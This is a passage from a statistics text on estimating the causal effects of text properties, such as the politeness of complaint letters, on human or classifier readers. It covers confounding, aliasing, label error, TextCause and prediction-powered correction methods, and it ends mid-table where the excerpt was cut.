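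A robustness value is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so Lin and colleagues left out information they knew to be relevant and measured the loss. In Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, they dropped word categories such as exercise and healing, and separately masked the drug names and mentions of body weight. None of these omissions was enough to put the sign of their preferred estimate in doubt. The estimate was still very imprecise, however, and its confidence interval included zero.

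### Aliasing in published experiments

Fong and Grimmer collected 51 political science articles, which show how often researchers rely on such assumptions. For each article, they recorded whether something else in the text might account for the treatment's effect (they call this aliasing) and whether the study had only one text per condition.

| Type of experiment | Articles | Possible aliasing | One text per condition | Both |
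|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% | 62% |
| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% | 46% |
| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

These percentages work out to 29 articles with possible aliasing and 47 with a single text per condition. Conjoint experiments, which ask people to judge profiles made up of many attributes, avoid aliasing because the researcher randomizes each attribute independently of the others. But all five conjoint experiments used one wording for each condition.

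Fong and Grimmer give the example of a study by the political scientists Ali Valenzuela and Melissa Michelson of whether appeals to ethnic identity raise turnout. The treatment text made such an appeal, while the control text encouraged people to recycle. Only the treatment text asked people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, so the reminder might have caused any rise in turnout.

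With one text per condition, adjustment cannot solve this problem, even if the researcher measures every difference between the texts. Everyone who saw the ethnic appeal also saw the reminder, and nobody else did. In the simple bias formula, δ is 1, so the estimate includes the reminder's full effect. Overlap also fails, since no text has the appeal without the reminder. The researcher could redefine the treatment as the whole package, but then the result would be hard to connect to any theory of ethnic appeals.

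The usual advice is to write two texts that differ only in the treatment. Even when this succeeds, the result holds only for that pair of texts. A researcher who wrote one negative and one positive advertisement, neither about policy, would estimate an effect of −5 points. If both advertisements discussed policy, she would estimate −11. Each estimate is correct for its pair, but the average effect is −8, and she can't learn from one pair whether the effect varies. Most vignette experiments, in which people respond to a short invented scenario, therefore also need to assume no interaction, meaning that the treatment has the same effect whatever else the text contains. Fong and Grimmer prefer to write many texts for each condition, as they did in an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong.

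### Which properties to adjust for

If some advertisements of each kind are about policy, the researcher can measure policy focus and compare advertisements that match on it. In the confounded campaign study, she would find effects of −5 and −11 points in the two groups and, weighting each by one half, the correct −8. Fong and Grimmer emphasize that, unlike in other observational research, every possible confounder of this kind is in the text. An analyst of letters who thinks of a new confounder can reread the letters, whereas an economist who forgot to ask about family income cannot collect it later.

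The analyst cannot adjust for every other property. Fong and Grimmer show this with an artificial property, created by switching the treatment label for 20 percent of the treated texts and 20 percent of the untreated ones. This property is strongly correlated with the treatment and appears to affect the response, so it violates the fourth assumption. In the complaints office, two codebooks for politeness that agreed on four letters out of five would cause the same problem. Each would look like a confounder of the other, and an analyst who adjusted for one while studying the other would lose most of the effect. The properties she adjusts for therefore have to be conceptually distinct from the treatment.

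Among these, Fong and Grimmer recommend starting with properties that are common and likely to matter to readers. The bias formula shows why rare properties are less urgent. If half of the letters are polite and 2 percent of all letters mention a lawyer, the share that mention one can differ between polite and rude letters by at most 4 percentage points. Even if mentioning a lawyer changes the wait by ten days, the bias is at most 0.4 days.

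The analyst should also not adjust for properties that the treatment causes, such as the tone of a negative advertisement. Suppose that politeness saves a customer three days. One day is saved by the courteous words, and two are saved because polite customers usually ask the bank to look into a fee, while rude ones demand a fix. If the analyst adjusts for the type of request, she compares polite requests to look into a fee with the rare rude ones, and finds only the one-day effect of the courteous words.

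A useful test is whether the property would have been different if the same customer had chosen the other tone. The topic would be the same, because the bank charged the fee before she wrote, so the analyst should adjust for topic. The accusation "You took $35 from me" would probably change, so it is part of the treatment. Length is harder to classify, because courtesies add words but customers with complicated cases also write more.

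By this standard, Fong and Grimmer's own adjustment for sentiment is questionable. A tweet that attacks the media contains hostile words for much the same reason that a negative advertisement has a hostile tone. Some of the 3.6 points they attributed to sentiment may therefore be part of the effect of attacking. Republicans rated these tweets lower than others with or without the adjustment, so the main finding doesn't depend on it.

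### Facts that readers infer

Even if two letters differ only in their courtesies, the clerk may draw different conclusions about their writers. He might assume that the polite customer is older or in less of a hurry. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) study such inferences in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if readers of both end up with the same beliefs about the background. They found awareness of the issue in only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

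Dafoe and colleagues expected violations to follow real-world correlations. If readers know roughly which things go together, and update their beliefs by the laws of probability, a label will change their beliefs about everything correlated with it. In July 2015 they tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about an unnamed country that was building nuclear weapons. The text described the country as a democracy or as not a democracy. Respondents said whether they would support using force against it, and answered placebo questions about ten background facts, such as the country's region, wealth and religion. The placebo questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to see these facts as results of democracy.

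In the basic version, the label shifted the answers to all ten questions. People who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. If these people were less willing to attack it, a researcher could not tell whether the reason was democracy or the supposed alliance.

Telling people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating some background facts, such as trade and alliances, reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones but left large differences on region and religion. Stating one fact can also increase the difference on another. If the text puts the country in the Middle East, the words "not a democracy" become a stronger hint that most of its people are Muslim.

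The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decides the type of government. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the country stays a democracy, and in the other he dies and the army takes over. Readers can therefore infer little about the country's past from its type of government. This design reduced the imbalances for most questions, and people were still less willing to attack the democracy.

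Dafoe and colleagues discuss the limits of this design. It estimates the effect for countries that could plausibly go either way, and a president who survives a shooting may win sympathy. To check whether sympathy affected their result, they reversed the story, so that a dictator's death brought democracy, and got a similar result. The equivalent in the complaints office would be to tell clerks that a program had rewritten a randomly chosen half of the letters in a polite style. The courtesies would then reveal nothing about the customer, but clerks might respond differently to thanks they knew a program had added than to thanks from the customer.

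Fong and Grimmer treat this as a separate problem from aliasing, which arises when the text is constructed, before any reader draws a conclusion from it. When a codebook defines the treatment, the clerk's guesses about the customer are part of how politeness has its effect. They are bias only if the researcher wants the effect of politeness apart from what it suggests about the customer.

A classifier can produce a similar pattern, because it may have learned from its training data that courtesy and fees tend to occur together. An auditor who wants to know whether polite customers get lower scores should include the effect of this association, since it does lower their scores. If the reader is a language model, she can also ask it placebo questions about the customer after each version of the letter. Its answers would be suggestive at best, because they may not match what influenced its urgency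 rating.

### The confounded case with a classifier as reader

The same example can describe a classifier f in place of the voters, with politeness in place of negativity and a deadline for the bank's reply in place of policy focus. The numbers can stay the same, with turnout now read as an urgency score.

| Letter | Share of letters | Score from f |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, no deadline | 20% | 0.40 |
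| Rude, with deadline | 40% | 0.50 |
| Polite, no deadline | 30% | 0.35 |
| Polite, with deadline | 10% | 0.39 |

Politeness lowers the score by 0.05 in letters without a deadline and by 0.11 in letters with one. Half of the letters set a deadline, so the true effect is −0.08. An auditor who doesn't know that deadlines matter draws letters at random, scores them, and subtracts the average for rude letters from the average for polite ones. She doesn't need to recruit clerks and can score as many letters as she likes. If all letters of a given kind get the score in the table, her typical 95 percent confidence interval is as follows.

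| Letters scored | Typical interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.120 to −0.094 |
| 10,000 | −0.108 to −0.105 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.1068 to −0.1065 |

The intervals narrow around −0.107, and none of them contains −0.08. Scoring each letter a thousand times would not change this, because f always gives the same letter the same score. The error arises because politeness and deadlines seldom occur together in the letters, and it would disappear only if f did not depend on deadlines.

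Access to f does help once the auditor suspects deadlines. She can find δ without f, by counting the deadlines in polite and rude letters. She can then add a deadline to some letters, or remove one from others, and measure how much the score changes, which gives her γ. This lets her calculate the bias from a suspected property, whereas a researcher studying clerks would have to guess at it or run a new experiment for each property. The calculation is only as accurate as her edits, because a sentence that adds a deadline also adds length and perhaps some impatience.

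She can also write the letters that customers seldom wrote, such as polite ones with deadlines. If she changes the tone of every letter and keeps its deadline, the average change in score is −0.08, which is correct. But if she also changes "by Friday" to "when you have time" when she makes a rude letter polite, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and she records a change of −0.15 instead of the correct −0.11.

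Fong and Grimmer's point that every confounder is in the text comes closer to being true for a classifier than for a clerk. A clerk may have the customer's file open or remember her last call, but the score from f depends only on the input. The auditor can store that input in full, and anyone who doubts her result can examine it for other properties. She must store what f actually receives. If the bank's system cuts off long letters, a closing "thank you" may never reach f, and if the reader is a language model, the bank's instructions to it are also part of the input.

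An analyst can have a record of the input without knowing which of its properties matter. If she studies clerks, she can draw on her own experience of reading letters, and she would probably think of deadlines. She has no comparable experience of what changes a classifier's score, and the medical exam questions in the previous section showed that even a harmless paraphrase can change a language model's answer. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, avoid having to name the properties by taking what they adjust for from a generative model.

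A classifier allows one check that isn't possible with clerks. Because f always gives the same letter the same score, an outcome model with a complete list of properties could predict every score exactly. Any remaining error means that the list is incomplete or the model fits badly, whereas with clerks some of the error is ordinary disagreement between people. In Lin and colleagues' bound, the bias must be zero if σ is zero and overlap holds.

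Lin and colleagues tested a similar situation. They replaced the number of "helpful" votes on Amazon product reviews with the output of a formula based on ten word categories, such as internet slang, plus random noise. They then took each category in turn as the treatment and adjusted for two to nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the outcome model's error fell and the estimates moved closer to the known effects. Overlap got worse, but not by enough to cancel the gain, and the same trends appeared with a more complicated formula. Unlike the bank's auditor, the researchers knew all ten categories, because they had written the formula. Her list would have to grow until it predicted f's scores well, and a list that long may also reveal which letters are polite, in which case overlap fails.

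## Errors in labelling the treatment

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that the analyst knows which letters are polite. If she has 50,000 letters, she will probably label them with a program, which will make mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether they are related to the reader's response.

### Errors unrelated to the response

Suppose 300 of 1,000 letters are polite and the rest are rude. Clerks answer polite letters after 9 days on average and rude ones after 12, and nothing else about the letters affects the reply time, so the effect of politeness is −3 days. The labelling program correctly labels 90 percent of the polite letters (its sensitivity) and 80 percent of the rude ones (its specificity).

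| | Truly polite | Truly rude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled polite | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Labelled rude | 30 | 560 | 590 |

The program is correct for 66 percent of the letters it labels polite (its positive predictive value, or PPV) and 95 percent of those it labels rude (its negative predictive value, or NPV).

If the errors are unrelated to the response, the 140 mislabelled rude letters wait 12 days, like any other rude letters, and the 30 mislabelled polite ones wait 9. Letters labelled polite therefore wait 10.0 days on average and letters labelled rude wait 11.8. The apparent effect is −1.8 days. In general, with μ₁ and μ₀ for the average responses to truly polite and truly rude letters, and T̂ for the proxy label,

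E[Y | T̂=1] = PPV · μ₁ + (1 − PPV) · μ₀

E[Y | T̂=0] = (1 − NPV) · μ₁ + NPV · μ₀,

and subtracting gives

(PPV + NPV − 1) · (μ₁ − μ₀).

Here the factor is 0.66 + 0.95 − 1, or about 0.61. The program labels 83 percent of the letters correctly, but the estimated effect is 39 percent smaller than the true effect.

The factor also depends on how common the property is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 0.71 if half of the letters were polite and only 0.18 if 5 percent were. At 5 percent, most of the letters labelled polite would be rude.

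This shrinkage can lead an auditor to rank the concepts that influence a classifier in the wrong order. Suppose politeness lowers the urgency score by 0.15 and mentioning a lawyer lowers it by 0.10. A keyword search finds mentions of a lawyer almost perfectly, but errors in the politeness labels multiply the estimated effect of politeness by 0.61. Politeness then appears to lower the score by only about 0.09, so the auditor ranks it below mentioning a lawyer.

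### Errors related to another property

Shrinkage preserves the direction of the effect, but the estimated direction can be wrong if the errors depend on another property that affects the response. Suppose the program labels a letter polite if it finds enough words from a list of courtesies. Long letters contain more words, so they match the list more often, whatever their tone. The classifier f ignores tone and gives long letters a score of 0.6 and short ones 0.4.

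| Letters | Number | Labelled polite | Labelled rude | Score from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, long | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Polite, short | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Rude, long | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.6 |
| Rude, short | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.4 |

The true effect of politeness is zero, but 120 of the 190 letters labelled polite are long, compared with 80 of the 210 labelled rude. Letters labelled polite score 0.526 on average and those labelled rude score 0.476, so politeness appears to raise the score by 0.05.

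Tone and length are unrelated in these letters, so there is no aliasing in the texts. The labelling program created the association. If politeness actually lowered every score by 0.05, the apparent effect would still be positive, at about +0.02.

Knowing the program's overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Its PPV is 0.79 and its NPV is 0.76, so an analyst who believed that the errors were unrelated to the response would divide the estimate of 0.05 by 0.55 (PPV + NPV − 1). The result, 0.09, is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate.

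Comparing letters of the same length helps. All long letters score 0.6 and all short ones 0.4, so the apparent effect of politeness within each group is zero. If politeness lowered every score by 0.05, the comparison would give about −0.03, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

### Correcting the counts with a validation sample

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, adapt a correction from the literature on measurement error. The analyst needs a validation sample, a set of texts for which she knows both the program's label and the true one. From this sample she estimates two error rates: ε, the share of truly polite letters that the program labels rude, and δ, the share of truly rude letters that it labels polite. If the program labels n₁ letters polite and n₀ rude, the number of truly polite letters is

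[(1 − δ) · n₁ − δ · n₀] / (1 − ε − δ).

In the first example, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, so the formula gives (0.8 × 410 − 0.2 × 590) / 0.7 = 300, the correct number. (Wood-Doughty and colleagues define ε and δ differently, as the shares of letters with a given label whose true tone is the opposite. With those definitions their formula would give 591. Pryzant and colleagues, who use the same correction as a benchmark, define the rates as above.)

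The analyst corrects the counts separately for each combination of confounder and response, such as letters about fees that got a fast answer. She then computes the adjusted effect from the corrected counts. Using separate error rates for each combination lets the method handle labelling errors that are related to the response.

However, the formula can be unstable. If a program recognizes 60 percent of polite letters and 50 percent of rude ones, then 1 − ε − δ = 0.1, and the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. The error rates are also uncertain, because a validation sample of 200 letters, divided by topic, response and true tone, leaves about 25 in each group.

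Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested the correction on Yelp reviews. The treatment was a rating of four or five stars instead of one or two, and the response was whether any user had flagged the review as "Useful". They hid the ratings, predicted them from the words of the reviews, and compared the resulting estimates of the effect with the estimate from the actual ratings. The corrected estimates fluctuated enormously. On synthetic data, using the predictions without correction worked better, probably because the predictions were almost perfect. They suggest using the correction instead to calculate a range of effects under plausible error rates.

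### TextCause

Pryzant and colleagues wanted a method that needs no validation sample. They prove that, if the analyst adjusts for the other properties Z that affect the response, the estimate based on proxy labels approaches

E[(effect among texts with the same Z) × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)].

Among texts with the same Z, ε₀ is the share of those labelled "present" that lack the property, and ε₁ is the share of those labelled "absent" that have it. The bracket on the right is therefore PPV + NPV − 1 again, calculated for each value of Z. Errors may depend on length, as long as the analyst adjusts for it. Without the adjustment, the bias can be arbitrarily large.

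The result guarantees the right sign only if the labels are better than chance and the effect has the same direction for all texts. Suppose half of the letters are about stolen cards, where politeness raises the score by 0.10, and half are about fees, where it lowers the score by 0.20. The average effect is −0.05. If labelling errors multiply the effect by 0.9 for stolen cards but by only 0.2 for fees, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.20 = +0.025, which has the wrong sign.

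TextCause, the procedure built on this result, has two stages. The first improves the labels by distant supervision, which means training a classifier on imperfect labels that are easy to obtain. Pryzant and colleagues assume that a word list rarely labels a text wrongly as having the property but often misses texts that have it. They train a simple classifier to predict the word list's labels from all the words in a text. If the classifier gives the property a probability above one half in a text labelled "absent", they change the label to "present". With this rule, the estimated effect was 14.6 points, against a true effect of 15.5. When they also changed labels from "present" to "absent", the estimate fell to 10.0.

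The second stage adjusts for the text using DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT, which converts each text into a vector. Pryzant and colleagues train the model so that the vector predicts the response, with one set of weights for texts labelled "present" and another for texts labelled "absent". They then estimate the effect by outcome regression.

To test TextCause, they needed data where the true effect was known, so they simulated product clicks for 17,000 real Amazon music reviews. Positive reviews increased the simulated clicks, and product type confounded the relationship. The true effect ranged from 8 to 19 percentage points across eight settings.

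| Method | Average distance from the true effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Word-list labels, adjusted for product type | 4.43 |
| Improved labels, adjusted for product type | 2.51 |
| Word-list labels, adjusted for the text | 2.39 |
| Improved labels, adjusted for the text (TextCause) | 0.37 |
| Validation-sample correction with known error rates | 0.13 |

The combination worked much better than either stage alone. In all four settings with strong confounding, TextCause slightly overestimated the effect, for example 10.27 against a true 10.03, although Pryzant and colleagues write that methods which adjusted for the text always underestimated it. The differences are within the standard errors, but the proof assumes a perfect adjustment, which DistilBERT can only approximate.

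TextCause did less well on a harder test, for which Pryzant and colleagues chose a case where the true effect was −15.0 points but the word-list labels gave +6.3. TextCause estimated 0.5, with a standard error of 1.3. They regard this as support for the bound, since an estimate near zero no longer points in the wrong direction. But an analyst who got this result would conclude that the reviews had no effect, when the effect was large.

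TextCause also needs fairly accurate initial labels. When the labels were less than 90 percent accurate, simpler estimates were sometimes closer to the truth, and below 80 percent no method worked well.

In the study of real complaints, TextCause raised the estimated effect of politeness from 4.0 to 10.3 percent. Adjusting for the text alone gave 6.3 percent and changing the labels alone gave 9.6, so most of the increase came from relabelling. The argument for relabelling is weaker here than for the reviews. All the letters that Pryzant and colleagues relabelled as polite were in the quarter that a program had scored least polite. A word list may well miss polite letters, but it is less clear that such a program would give many of them its lowest scores.

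### Labels as instruments

The same problem arises when the analyst puts the proxy label into a regression with other variables. Fong and Tyler (2020), in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, show that ignoring the label's errors biases the estimates and understates their uncertainty, and that the bias doesn't disappear as the data grow. They propose a method that combines a small set of hand-labelled texts with predictions for the rest.

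The safest option is to analyse only the hand-labelled texts, which avoids the errors but leaves the other data unused. To use the remaining texts, Fong and Tyler treat the predicted label as an instrument, a variable that is related to the treatment and is connected to the response only through it. The analyst compares letters labelled polite with the other letters, and divides the difference in their average response by the difference in the share that are truly polite. In the first example, the average wait is 1.82 days shorter for letters labelled polite, and the share of truly polite letters is 61 percentage points higher. Dividing −1.82 by 0.61 gives the correct effect, −3 days.

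The method requires that, among letters with the same true tone and the same values of the other variables in the regression, the predicted label be unrelated to the response. This exclusion restriction fails in the example with long and short letters, unless the analyst includes length in the regression. In their online appendix, Fong and Tyler describe how to test the restriction with the hand-labelled texts. In the example, truly polite letters that the program labelled polite have an average score of 0.52, and those it labelled rude average 0.44. If the restriction held without length in the regression, these averages would be equal.

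Such a test can be weak when the readers are clerks. If the response is whether a clerk answers within 15 days, and the probabilities match these scores, a researcher with 400 hand-labelled letters would estimate the gap of 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.08, so she could easily miss it. With f as the reader, every score is exact, and the standard error would be about 0.014.

An analyst without hand labels might use a second program to label the texts. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, split a dataset into parts, construct a separate measure of the same concept from each part, and use the measures as instruments for one another. They applied the method to a study that had found, using more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, that speeches in language associated with women drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the estimated effect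 grew by 50 to 100 percent.

The method assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated and that a measure's errors average to zero for any given text. Canen and Enamorado explain that the estimate therefore concerns what the model measures on average. It corrects for random variation in a language model's answers, but not for a consistent tendency to mistake long letters for polite ones. Two programs with the error rates in the length example would share that tendency, even if their remaining errors were independent. Using one as an instrument for the other would turn the apparent effect of 0.05 into 0.14.

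Yes-or-no labels cause another difficulty. Their errors can't average out to zero, because a truly polite letter can only get a label that is right or too low. In the first example, a second program with the same accuracy and independent errors would give an estimate of −3 / 0.7, or −4.3 days. The uncorrected estimate was −1.8 days, so the true effect would at least lie between the two.

### Choosing at random which texts to label by hand

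Design-based supervised learning, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), requires no assumptions about the errors. The researcher chooses which texts experts will label, and every text must have a known chance of selection greater than zero.

They developed the method for texts as outcomes, such as whether a post contains hate speech. For each text they compute

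Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π) · (Y − ĝ),

where ĝ is the predicted label, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of selection. Most texts simply keep their prediction. If an expert labelled a text, the formula adds the error in its prediction, multiplied by 1/π, because the text also represents others that no expert read. On average the corrections cancel the errors, however bad the predictions are. To avoid overfitting, the researchers train the prediction model on one part of the data and apply it to another.

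Egami and colleagues say their setting does not cover text used as a predictor. But the same arithmetic works for a treatment label when the estimate is a difference in means. Suppose an analyst has 4,000 letters in the same proportions as the table of long and short letters, and people label a random tenth of them. For simplicity, assume the labelled letters have exactly the same proportions too.

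| | Letters | Sum of their scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled polite by the program | 1,900 | 1,000 | 0.526 |
| Minus rude letters (40 in the sample, times 10) | 400 | 220 | 0.550 |
| Plus missed polite letters (50 in the sample, times 10) | 500 | 220 | 0.440 |
| Corrected total for polite letters | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.500 |

The same calculation for rude letters also gives 0.500, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The analyst did not need to know that length caused the problem.

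In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90 percent accuracy produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. They also used a language model to estimate what share of the texts in various datasets belonged to a category. For misinformation, the model's labels were 78 percent accurate, and its estimate of the share was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had essentially no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. Poor model labels don't bias the corrected estimate, but they barely improve its precision. For toxic language, where the model was right only 57 percent of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone.

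*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar correction for means, quantiles and regression coefficients, again without assumptions about the program that makes the predictions. When the predictions are poor, the original version can give wider confidence intervals than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by relying less on poor predictions.

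The guarantee holds only if the analyst generates the predictions independently of the data she uses for the estimate, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. This condition is easy to violate in practice. If she rewrites her instructions to a language model until its labels match 200 hand-labelled letters, those letters will make the model look more accurate than it is, so she needs to label new ones to measure its errors.

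### Labels made by language models

Language models have made labelling cheap, but researchers disagree about how far to trust the labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers applied the same written instructions. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with one another more on texts the researchers disagreed about, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both people and capable models.

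Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't automatically treat a human label as correct when a model disagrees with it. Their evidence is limited because the panel was only three doctoral students in political science, who were testing their own hypothesis. The team also wrote most of the instructions from descriptions in the published articles, with help from a language model, but reached the same conclusions when it repeated the analysis with original, more detailed instructions from three papers.

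In several earlier evaluations that Nakamura and colleagues review, language models did better than human annotators at tasks such as classifying topics, but in another they struggled to follow political scientists' instructions for labelling complex concepts.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a good estimate of an effect, because it doesn't measure whether the errors are related to the response. In the example with long and short letters, the program was right 78 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent in the first example. But its errors made an effect appear where there was none, while the errors in the first example only made a real effect look smaller.

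Nakamura and colleagues' results also complicate every remedy that relies on hand labels, because there may be no true label when careful readers disagree about whether a letter is polite. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the expert labels. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts on which language models disagree, using these texts to improve the instructions, and reporting a range of estimates that allows for the remaining ambiguity.

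### Readers who perceive the property differently

Disagreement may itself be part of what the researcher wants to study. A clerk who misses the courtesies in a letter can't be reacting to politeness as he perceives it. Imai and Nakamura estimate the effect of perceived politeness by using the codebook label as an instrument. Their estimator is

β = E[ E(Y | T=1, d(R)) − E(Y | T=0, d(R)) ] / E[ E(T̃ | T=1, d(R)) − E(T̃ | T=0, d(R)) ].

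T is the codebook label, T̃ is whether the reader perceived the property, and d(R) is a summary of the text's other properties, which a neural network learns from a language model's internal representation of the text. The estimate is the label's effect on the response divided by its effect on perception. Suppose 70 percent of clerks perceive politeness in letters labelled polite and 10 percent in letters labelled rude. If letters labelled polite get an answer 1.5 days sooner, the estimate is −1.5 / (0.7 − 0.1) = −2.5 days.

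This is the average effect among clerks who perceive politeness only when the label is "polite". It does not measure the effect among clerks who never perceive politeness or who perceive it in every letter. The network predicts both the response and the perception under each label, and a separate model estimates the propensity score. Imai and Nakamura combine these with double machine learning, which keeps moderate errors in the models from causing much bias.

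The estimator needs two assumptions beyond those needed to estimate the effect of the label. One is monotonicity, which means that adding the property never makes a reader less likely to perceive it. Imai and Nakamura find this reasonable for their example, military service in a candidate's biography, since readers are unlikely to perceive military service that isn't there. It is less reasonable for politeness, because a clerk might read a plain complaint as civil but take the same complaint with an added "Thank you so much" as sarcasm.

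The other assumption is that the label affects the response only through perception. Imai and Nakamura concede that this may not hold, because courteous words could improve a clerk's mood without his noticing them. Asking a clerk whether a letter is polite also draws his attention to its tone, so a researcher may prefer to ask after the clerk has decided how soon to answer.

When f replaces the clerk, there is no perception to ask about. Even if f is a language model that can answer a question about tone, the auditor has no reason to assume that politeness affects the score only through that answer.

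### When the labeller and the classifier make the same mistakes

The formulas for label error apply to f just as they do to clerks, but with f the errors can be more likely to be related to the response. Developers often build classifiers by adapting a pretrained model, a general-purpose network that has already learned from a large collection of text. If the bank built f this way and the auditor built her politeness labeller from the same pretrained model, both may fail to distinguish the same kinds of letters. The same risk arises if the auditor asks a language model to label letters for politeness and the bank uses that same model to score urgency.

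Suppose an auditor has 500 sincerely polite letters, 400 openly rude ones and 100 sarcastic ones, and the letters differ only in tone. Her codebook counts sarcasm as rude, but neither f nor her labeller distinguishes the sarcastic letters from the sincerely polite ones.

| Letters | Number | Correct label | Labeller's label | Score from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely polite | 500 | Polite | Polite | 0.30 |
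| Openly rude | 400 | Rude | Rude | 0.50 |
| Sarcastic | 100 | Rude | Polite | 0.30 |

With the correct labels, rude letters have an average score of 0.46, so the difference between polite and rude letters is −0.16. With the labeller's labels, it is −0.20. If the labeller had instead mislabelled 100 rude letters at random, the difference would have been −0.13. The labels are 90 percent accurate in both cases, but the labeller's systematic errors exaggerate the effect, while random errors shrink it.

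Several of the remedies then fail. Dividing by PPV + NPV − 1, as the instrument method does in this simple case, makes the estimate worse, moving it from −0.20 to −0.24. Adding a second labeller built from the same pretrained model leaves the estimate at −0.20, because the second labeller makes the same mistake. The validation-sample correction can't be computed for letters that score 0.30. The labeller marks all of them polite, whatever their true tone, so 1 − ε − δ is zero and the auditor can't divide by it. She can avoid the division by directly estimating what share of the letters with a given label and score are truly polite. That share depends on how common sarcasm is, so she has to estimate it from a random sample of the letters she is studying.

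The TextCause bound doesn't help either, because it requires the score to depend only on the true tone and the properties the auditor adjusts for. Here the score also depends on whether the rudeness is sarcastic. If she takes her adjustment representation from the same pretrained model, that representation will probably miss the sarcasm too. Even if it captured the sarcasm, she would have no overlap, because every sarcastic letter is labelled "polite".

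Choosing letters at random for hand labelling still works, because it makes no assumptions about the program's errors. If people label a random 100 of the 1,000 letters, they will find about 10 sarcastic ones that the program marked polite. Each of these represents ten letters in the full set, so the correction moves about 100 letters from the polite group to the rude group, which restores the estimate of −0.16. The hand labellers should not see the program's label or the score from f, since either could influence their judgement.

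An auditor who can hand-label only a few letters could label a random half of those on which several labelling programs disagree and a random 5 percent of the rest, then multiply the corrections by 2 and by 20 respectively. The method of Egami and colleagues allows such unequal probabilities, provided that she knows them and none is zero. If she labelled only the letters on which the programs disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues' workflow might suggest, she would miss the sarcastic letters if all the programs mislabelled them in the same way.

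## Adjusting for the rest of the text

Even with correct labels, the analyst has to compare polite letters with rude ones that resemble them in everything else that affects the reader. Everything else is in the text, but she can't adjust for the whole text. The text also determines the label, so no polite letter has a rude counterpart with the same words.

### Why the whole text is too much

Outcome regression needs the average response to rude letters that match each polite letter. If the analyst matches on the complete text X, then for the polite complaint about the $35 fee she needs

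E(Y | T=0, X = "Could you please look into the $35 fee on my May statement? Thank you for your help.").

No rude letter has this wording, so the expression is an average over an empty set and is undefined, however many letters we collect.

Weighting fails less visibly. A letter's full text determines whether it is polite or rude, so the probability of its actual tone is 1 and its weight is also 1. The weighted averages therefore equal the plain averages. In the office with 200 letters, the analyst would report that politeness delays an answer by five days, although within each topic it speeds up the answer by one day.

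A neural network given both the label and the text will also produce an estimate, but Gui and Veitch point out that it can ignore the label, because the text already contains the same information. It would then predict the same response whichever label the analyst supplied, and the estimated effect would be zero.

The usual compromise is an adjustment representation, a vector that summarizes the text. Lin and colleagues think it reasonable to assume overlap in this case, because a summary always leaves something out and so cannot fully determine the label. That depends on what it leaves out, as a result by Neubrander and colleagues shows. Let e be the propensity score given the representation, and let R be the lowest error rate that any program could achieve when it predicts the label from the representation. For any margin α below one half,

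Pr(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R / α.

The proof takes one step. If a letter's propensity score lies between α and 1 − α, the best guess about its label is wrong with probability at least α, so the share of such letters multiplied by α can't exceed the overall error rate.

R is unknown, but any real program's error rate on new letters is at least R, so the analyst can use that rate in the formula instead. If a program can tell polite letters from rude ones with 2 percent errors, at most 20 percent of the letters have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the office, someone who knew only the topic would guess "rude" for stolen cards and "polite" for fees, and would be wrong 20 percent of the time. A vector that lets a program predict tone with only 2 percent errors therefore contains a lot of information about tone that is unrelated to topic, and this extra information destroys the overlap. With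 real letters, the analyst doesn't know the error rate for guesses based on the confounders alone, because she doesn't know what the confounders are.

### Two predicted responses in place of the text

Gui and Veitch's solution is to adjust for just two numbers per letter. Their estimand, the controlled direct effect, changes only the words that depend on tone alone and holds the rest of the letter fixed. Let Q(t, x) be the expected response to letter x if its label were t. In their causal model, the tone-only words affect the reader only through the label. Q(0, x) and Q(1, x) therefore depend only on what the analyst wants to hold fixed, and she can adjust for the pair

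η(x) = (Q(0, x), Q(1, x)).

In the office, the pair looks like this.

| Topic | Expected wait if rude | Expected wait if polite | Share of polite letters |
|---|---|---|---|
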